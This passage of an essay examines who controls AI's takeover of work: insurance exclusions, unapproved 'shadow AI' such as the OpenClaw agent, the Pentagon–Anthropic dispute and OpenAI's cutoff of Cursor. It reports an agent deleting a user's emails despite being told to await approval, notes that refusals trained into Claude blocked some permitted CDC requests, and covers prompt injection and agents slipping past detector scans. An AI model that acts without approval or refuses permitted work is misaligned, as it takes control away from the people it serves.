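Liability has much less effect on a firm that couldn't pay a judgment. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. A company with $20,000 in assets loses at most $20,000 whether a court awards $50,000 or $5 million against it. With these numbers, the check is worth its cost only to a firm with more than about $31,000 to lose. The exclusion also hurts the rival, which would have collected $300,000 from an insured retailer but can get almost nothing from this one.

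An exclusion also can't influence a firm that doesn't know its policy contains one. Fenwick warns of "quiet" erosion of cover, in which insurers change definitions or basic wording and customers find out only when they make a claim. According to Rosanes, large construction companies have risk managers who watch for such changes, but small contractors depend on their brokers.

When a firm does respond to liability, it may do so without employing anyone. Air Canada said it would update its chatbot. Aesthetify changed its chatbot's instructions and added a word filter, which probably cost much less than paying a person to read every answer. The baby-products retailer could stop its chatbot from discussing competitors at all. These precautions are sensible and show deployers controlling what their AI does, but they don't preserve human work. The exclusions may do slightly more for employment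 because they apply only to AI. A general liability policy still covers a clerk who defames a competitor in an email she wrote herself, so a retailer that can't get AI cover has a small added reason to have people answer sensitive questions.

Most chatbot errors cost customers too little for anyone to sue. Moffatt waited fifteen months for C$812. At the boiler-repair company in the earlier example, a booking error costs the customer $300 and the company $100, and review costs $2 per booking. Liability would make review worthwhile for the company only if at least a third of the affected customers recovered their $300. If each claim also cost the company $1,000 to handle, one in thirteen would be enough, but probably far fewer would bother to claim. Losses that customers don't recover stay outside *s*, even if the law holds the company responsible for them.

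The Hamm case suggests one way to make deployers take small harms into account. Verbraucherzentrale NRW could sue without finding a patient who had lost money, because German law lets qualified consumer associations sue to stop misleading statements. The threatened fine of €250,000 is also large enough to matter to a small clinic. The association's evidence was the chatbot's answers to three simple questions. A consumer group can test any public chatbot this way, but it can't question the software an insurer uses to deny claims or an employer uses to reject applicants.

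## Employees who use AI without approval

*Shadow AI is* the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge. It complicates the claim that deployers decide what work AI takes over, because an employee can hand over part of her job before management has considered the question. It can also affect insurance, since some insurers cover only the AI models a customer has declared, and a company can't declare a tool it doesn't know its employees are using.

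In an early case in 2023, Samsung banned generative AI at work after finding that staff had put confidential source code into a public chatbot (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). In early 2026, employers in South Korea and China restricted OpenClaw, a free AI agent that could fetch confidential files by itself.

### Three forms of shadow AI

An employee who uses a personal chatbot for work reveals only what she pastes into it. If she asks it to summarize one contract, it can't open the firm's other contracts, and she has to email the summary herself.

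Employees also use AI features that appear inside software the employer has already approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists these embedded features alongside consumer tools and personal accounts. For example, a firm might have approved a video-meeting program in 2022, before the supplier added a button that transcribes and summarizes every call. An employee who clicks the button may reasonably think the firm approved it, although the firm may never have made a decision about it.

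An AI agent that runs with an employee's work credentials can open whatever she can and act in her name. By installing one, she makes three of the deployer's four decisions for her own job: which tasks to automate, what the software may do unaided, and how much of its output anyone checks. She can't make the fourth, which is how many staff to keep, but as long as she hides the time she saves, management can't easily use it to justify cutting jobs.

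### What OpenClaw could reach

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, launched OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, users install it on their own computers, connect it to a language model of their choice, and give it orders through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack.

OpenClaw can run commands, control a browser, and read and write files. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, an employee who connects it to Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 also lets it reach her emails, documents, calendar and access tokens, and an intruder could use those tokens to get into other company systems. Fortune (2026) warned that OpenClaw could leak data, carry out unintended commands or be manipulated through prompt injection, which a criminal could attempt by emailing the employee.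 Krebs on Security (2026) reported that some users made an attack easier by leaving OpenClaw's control page open to the internet.

The agent could also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting her emails anyway. She told it twice to stop, then ran to the computer and shut it down. The large inbox had likely filled the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier text and lost her instruction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The inbox was personal, so this wasn't shadow AI, but it shows that an employee who thinks an agent needs her approval to act may be relying only on an instruction that the agent can lose.

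### Why approval steps missed it

Companies often review software when somebody buys it or asks the IT department to install it. OpenClaw is free, and TechTarget notes that employees can install it without administrator privileges, so they may start using it without triggering a review. A formal approval process like a bank's can't start until somebody makes an entry in an inventory.

Monitoring doesn't easily reveal unapproved AI use. Canale and Soulis explain that a company can see an encrypted connection from its network to an outside service, but not which program opened it. An agent that keeps such a connection open while running commands looks much like an ordinary script or a code editor. They tested several ways of finding agents on one Windows computer, using 12 simulated agents and various harmless programs. Two simple rules based on behavior wrongly flagged every harmless program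 that behaved like an agent. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of these programs and found every agent in most runs.

However, it detected an intermittently running agent in about one scan out of three. If the company scans once an hour and each scan independently has a one-in-three chance of detecting the agent, the company has a 96 percent chance of finding it within an eight-hour day. An employee who runs an agent once, for ten minutes between scans, would probably escape notice.

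Canale and Soulis also argue that agents could cause unapproved software to multiply, because agents write scripts and set up other tools, some of which are also agents. If a company starts with 100 such tools, and they produce 10 percent more each month while the IT department removes 5 percent, the company will have about 180 after a year. If the department removes 15 percent a month instead, about 54 will remain. The researchers say their model is not a measurement, and nobody yet knows the real rates.

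### The restrictions of early 2026

By February 8, 2026, about three months after OpenClaw launched, the South Korean internet companies Kakao and Naver had told staff not to use it on their internal networks. Kakao also barred it from work devices and said it was doing so to protect "the company's information assets," according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. Dong-Ilbo's *AI 맘대로 PC 조작… 네이버 등 ‘오픈클로’ 금지령* (2026) described this as the first time Korean companies had blocked a particular AI service over security since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the year before. Samsung and the chipmaker SK Hynix already kept outside AI off their networks.

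In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received warnings against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some barred employees from installing it even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Staff at several had to report existing installations so that they could be checked for security and possibly removed. These details come from unnamed sources in a Bloomberg story, which The Star reprinted as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story. But China's cybersecurity authority also advised against such installations in its own notice, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.

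Some organizations in China supported OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reported that Tencent and Alibaba had launched compatible tools and that a district of Shenzhen had proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications.

These reports don't say how many employees had installed OpenClaw at any of the organizations, or trace a leak to one of them. TechTarget cites researchers who found more than a million copies exposed to the internet, but many of those probably belonged to hobbyists. The restrictions are therefore better evidence of what employers feared than of what their staff had done.

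### How common unapproved use is

The largest survey on the subject predates OpenClaw, so it mostly describes chatbots. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG began surveying people in 47 countries in November 2024, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. The resulting report, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that 44 percent of employees who used AI said they had used it in ways that went against their employer's policies or guidelines, including 13 percent who said they did so "rarely". It also found that 48 percent had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool, and 61 percent had at some time avoided revealing their use of AI.

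The survey also compared employees by what they said about their employer's policy on generative AI:

| Employer's policy | Share of respondents | Admit breaking rules, for example by uploading company data |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6% | 67% |
| Policy or guidance on use | 34% | 56% |
| No policy | 41% | 33% |
| Don't know | 19% | 38% |

The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. The table is weak evidence for this because its last column leaves out people who obeyed a ban by never using AI. Suppose that at a company with no ban, 60 of 100 employees use AI and 20 of them break a rule. At a similar company with a ban, only 15 use AI and 10 of them break a rule. Under the ban, the share of users who break rules is twice as high, but half as many people break them. A ban can also raise the share by turning ordinary use into a violation, and a company may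 adopt a ban because its staff were already careless.

The 33 percent in the third row is odd because these employees said their employer had no policy on generative AI. Some may have been thinking of older rules on confidentiality. Others may not have known the rules, since 56 percent of AI users had used an AI tool at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

Many Danish workers use AI chatbots without encouragement from their employers, though use is more common with it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a finding by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard that 41 percent of Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. In a later survey by the two economists, 83 percent of workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had used them, compared with 47 percent of those without encouragement. Employers may encourage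 chatbots mainly in jobs where they are useful, which would make encouragement seem more effective than it is. Workers without encouragement may still have had permission, so the 47 percent figure doesn't measure unapproved use.

A much weaker figure that got more attention comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project. The report said that workers at over 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription. The project interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, who were not a random sample. The 90 percent is also a share of companies, not workers. If only one worker in ten used a personal tool, asking 30 people at each company would still turn up at least one user at about 96 percent of companies.

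Companies that sell security products have an interest in alarming numbers, and people often repeat those numbers loosely. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches found that one in five of the breached organizations it examined had a breach involving shadow AI. Canale and Soulis first report this correctly, but later write that one in five of all organizations had such a breach. If one organization in ten had a breach of any kind, only one in fifty would have had one involving shadow AI.

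### What the employee gains and the firm risks

An employee can gain from using a tool that costs her employer more than it saves her. In a hypothetical example, an analyst at a consulting firm takes an hour to write a report and values her time at $40 an hour. Using a personal chatbot halves that time, which saves her $20. Each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking client data, which would cost the firm $500,000, or an average of $50 per report. She also has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting caught and losing her job, which would cost her $50,000, or an average of $5 per report. She still comes out $15 ahead per report on average.

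An employee who uses AI without approval has good reason to hide it. If her manager knew that a report took her half an hour, he might give her twice as many. In Danish research, the spread of chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours.

Secrecy also makes review worse. A manager who knows an analyst rarely makes mistakes may read only one in ten of her reports. He would probably check more if he knew a chatbot had written them. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66 percent of AI users had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, and 56 percent had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

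Now suppose the firm raises its target from eight reports a day to twelve. The analyst would need twelve hours to meet it without AI, but she needs only six with the chatbot. If each extra report is worth $60 to the firm, it gains $240 a day, but the added risk of a leak costs it an average of $600 a day. Her manager sees only the $240, so the target looks like a success until a leak happens, which at twelve reports a day is about once every three years.

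### Whether management has decided or lost control

A manager who sets a target that staff can't meet without AI, but provides no approved tool, is in effect choosing unapproved use while still being able to blame employees for it. The business-software company that ordered double output at least paid for its engineers' tools. Managers may also knowingly allow employees to break a ban. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, five of the eight participants whose employers banned generative AI said they used it anyway. One participant with some supervisory responsibility had "turned a blind eye" to others' use because their work seemed better.

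Senior management can also send conflicting signals. Meta reportedly rewarded heavy use of AI, then eased off while urging employees to use its own agent, which resembles OpenClaw (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*). An employee whose value seems to depend on how much AI she uses has less reason to ask which tools the company allows.

There is little direct evidence that targets cause unapproved use. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 48 percent of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. Employees under more strain also reported more complacent use of AI. The correlation was 0.31, so strain accounts statistically for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use. Complacent use might also cause some of the strain.

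Pressure from management doesn't explain every case. The blind and low-vision professionals had their own reasons, since an AI tool can help someone who has trouble following a meeting and its chat window at the same time. A programmer who installs OpenClaw to tidy her inbox may be under no pressure. If her employer bans such agents, takes reasonable steps to enforce the ban, and still doesn't find hers, it is hard to say that management decided to use one. The organization has lost control of part of her work, though it still sets her workload and decides whether to keep her.

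Unapproved use therefore weakens the claim that deployers decide how AI is used, but mainly for which tool employees choose and how much anyone checks its output. The AI's developer doesn't make those choices either, except where a supplier adds features to approved software.

Unapproved use also affects how governments should design measures aimed at deployers. An employer that is responsible only for the AI it knows about has a reason not to look for more. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees cause in the course of their work, whether or not management knew about the tool, and this gives them a better reason to find out. The consulting firm would then have to count the $600 a day against its $240.

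### Bans, approved tools and amnesties

Bans keep some people from using AI. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 27 percent of employees never intentionally used AI at work, and 14 percent of those, or about 4 percent of all employees, said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. The interviews with blind and low-vision professionals show that other people break bans, but eight people are too few to estimate how many. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as taking no special measures, but its result depends on assumed numbers, not on observed companies.

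An approved tool gives employees less reason to break the rules, provided it is good enough. The consulting firm's analyst might compare these options:

| Tool | Time saved per report | Worth to her | Her expected cost if caught | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal chatbot | 30 minutes | $20.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Good approved tool | 25 minutes | $16.67 | None | $16.67 |
| Poor approved tool | 10 minutes | $6.67 | None | $6.67 |

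She would switch to the good tool, even though the personal chatbot is faster, but not to the poor one. With the poor tool, she could hardly meet her target of twelve reports a day, because they would take her ten hours.

The evidence from real workplaces is less encouraging. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70 percent of AI users used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer. Those shares add up to 112 percent, so at least 12 percent used both, more than a quarter of those who used an employer's tool. Some employers may have allowed both. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* studied workers whose firms gave them Microsoft's Copilot. Even at the firm with the highest use, workers used it in 75 percent of weeks on average.

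TechTarget recommends against banning agents outright and suggests running OpenClaw only on isolated machines, with its own limited credentials. An agent without access to real email and files is much safer but less useful, so an employee may still prefer to run her own.

An *amnesty* lets employees disclose, without punishment, the tools they already use. The Chinese instructions to report OpenClaw installations were similar, but Bloomberg's account mentions no promise of leniency, and the employer might remove the software. If the analyst disclosed her chatbot and the firm took it away and gave her nothing in return, she would lose $15 per report. She would have more reason to disclose it if the firm might approve it or replace it with something nearly as good.

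No study seems to have measured whether amnesties reduce shadow AI, but older research shows that companies don't always remove the unapproved software they find. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 such systems, which companies phased out, replaced, or kept under official management. When Canale and Soulis's own detector finds an AI agent, it shows the employee a notice that she has to acknowledge, rather than blocking the agent. The notice could prompt a conversation about why she needed the agent, but the researchers tested only whether the detector finds agents, not whether employees stop using them.

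## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on use

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its Claude models for two purposes, but the company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. Employers that ban an AI tool often have the same problem with their staff. In 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to end its federal business. The dispute tests the claim that deployers decide what work AI takes over, because a developer tried to keep part of that decision for itself.

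### What each side asked for

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This account of the negotiations comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. The terms for the Pentagon were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

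In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

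Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two limits. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" in choosing and attacking targets. He supported partially autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical for defense, and had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He opposed mass surveillance on the grounds that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

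Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier set the limits. The two sides may also have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance", as Fortune noted in *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the Pentagon's last compromise contained legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

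How much human review the limit would require depends on what "autonomous" means. Suppose software picks 200 targets a day and an officer approves each one in three seconds. Amodei's definition might not cover this system because a person is formally involved, even though the officer checks little more than Cigna's doctors did. Anthropic wanted to guarantee some human role, but the limit Amodei described would have let the Pentagon decide how much the human actually did.

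### What the government did

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label the government normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

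Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

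The negotiations continued in the meantime, but the two sides never reached a deal. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side controlled

| | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Making a contract | Whether to sell Claude, and on what terms | Whether to buy it, and from whom |
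| Preparing a model | What it trained the model to do or refuse | Testing and approving the model before use |
| Using the model | Contract terms it had no technical way to enforce | Which tasks to give Claude, and who checked its work |
| Ending the relationship | Whether to supply new models | When to remove Claude and what to replace it with |
| Outside the contract | Public criticism and lawsuits | Bans, designations and the threat of compulsion |

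Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. In court the government stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model.

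Anthropic does influence its models through training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone had acted in bad faith. Still, a refusal trained into a model can stop a deployer more effectively than a contract clause, because the deployer can't simply ignore it.

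The Pentagon had much more power over Anthropic as part of the government than as a customer. As a customer, it could have ended an agreement worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons.

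### The argument that the government should decide

The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a software company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, the military's options would depend on whose product it had bought. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military operations.

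Another argument against the limits is that an officer who needs an answer within minutes can't wait for a company to discuss an exception. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

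These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier. Amodei accepted that it could, and offered to help it switch without disrupting operations. But Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude even in its payroll department, and these reasons are much weaker support for that.

The appeal to lawful use also depends on the law being adequate. If the government can legally buy everyone's location data, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out the surveillance Amodei described. Supporters of the Pentagon's position can reply that Congress should close this gap, rather than a company through its own policy.

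### The argument that a supplier may refuse

Anthropic's case is strongest on weapons. A developer knows how its model tends to fail, and a manufacturer is usually right not to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei also said that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That distinction would blur if officers had to phone Anthropic for an exemption, but a fixed ban on a type of weapon requires no such call.

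The Pentagon also tests models and knows more than Anthropic about war, so it could reasonably disagree about whether a system was reliable enough. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend on safety grounds, because Amodei's main concern was that the technology would work too well. That concern involves a political judgment, which Anthropic has no special authority to make for the country.

But Anthropic was deciding only for its own product. Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends on the government's alternatives. If several developers sell comparable models, the government can buy from one that accepts its terms. If only one model can do the job, or every leading developer refuses, private companies have in effect set national policy. Hegseth weakened his own complaint about a veto when he told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon could choose from many other vendors.

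### What other developers agreed to

By late February, Elon Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon and Google was close to one, according to a New York Times report cited by Common Dreams. OpenAI announced a deal around the time the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was describing a competitor that had just won business Anthropic was losing.

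Hegseth said the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, but some of their employees evidently shared them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google signed in a personal capacity.

This competition greatly limits what one developer can achieve through its terms. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude from being used in a way the company considered dangerous, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from trying the same thing with another model.

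### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The Pentagon could still choose a different AI vendor.

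The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge to the other designation. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, and on September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the second law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future model would refuse work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized.

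Under the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported. That may overstate the ruling, but a supplier whose software refuses certain tasks would have some reason to worry. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court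 to grant one because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on.

On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two in the court record. The same article cites an earlier CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. If that report is correct, the Pentagon was relying on Claude while trying to stop using it.

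### What an ordinary firm can do

An ordinary firm can't designate its supplier a national security risk, and it may also have less technical freedom than the Pentagon had. Anthropic's commercial service includes safeguards that can detect prohibited uses as they happen and sometimes intervene. But on the Pentagon's version, the monitoring software could only record risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't see.

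A developer can't see what happens to a model's output just by monitoring the model. Suppose a developer's terms require a doctor to read the patient's file before a health insurer denies a claim. The developer might see that the insurer is using the model to assess claims, but it couldn't see whether a doctor had read the file. A developer can therefore enforce a ban on a whole type of use much more easily than a rule about human review.

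The insurer can also switch to a competing model that costs the same and comes without the rule. In this invented example, obeying the rule costs the insurer $400,000 a year in doctors' time. The competing model's extra mistakes would cost it $150,000 a year, and switching would cost $300,000 once. The insurer would save $250,000 a year and recover the cost of switching in about 14 months, but the patients might be worse off.

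If every major developer imposed the same rule, the insurer would have to obey it, break it secretly or stop using AI for claims. Developers' terms could then shape human work across a whole industry, much as a law does. But developers, like vendors of CV-screening software, have a commercial reason to require little review, so the rule is unlikely to last without an agreement among them or a law requiring it.

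### OpenAI and Cursor

Developers can also cut off a customer because of who owns it. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. On August 28, 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a code editor in which programmers use AI models, OpenAI said it intended to end the editor's access to its models. SpaceX also develops AI, so Cursor now belonged to a competitor. OpenAI proposed a cutoff date of November 12, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice, compared with the six months the Pentagon had allowed itself to replace Claude.

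A software firm whose engineers used OpenAI's models in Cursor would lose access to them there without having broken any rule. The Pentagon could have kept Claude by accepting two limits on its use, but the firm could not keep its access by promising anything about how it used the models. It could move its engineers to another editor that still offered OpenAI's models, or choose a different model in Cursor. Either change would take time, and a new model might make different mistakes from the ones the firm's reviewers had learned to look for.

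OpenAI's decision removed an option that deployers had been using, which counts against any version of the thesis in which developers have no say. But it had much less effect on how deployers divided the work. The firm's managers could still decide whether AI wrote the code, which changes it could merge by itself, and how many changes a person had to read. They would lose those choices only if no other developer sold a model good enough for the job.
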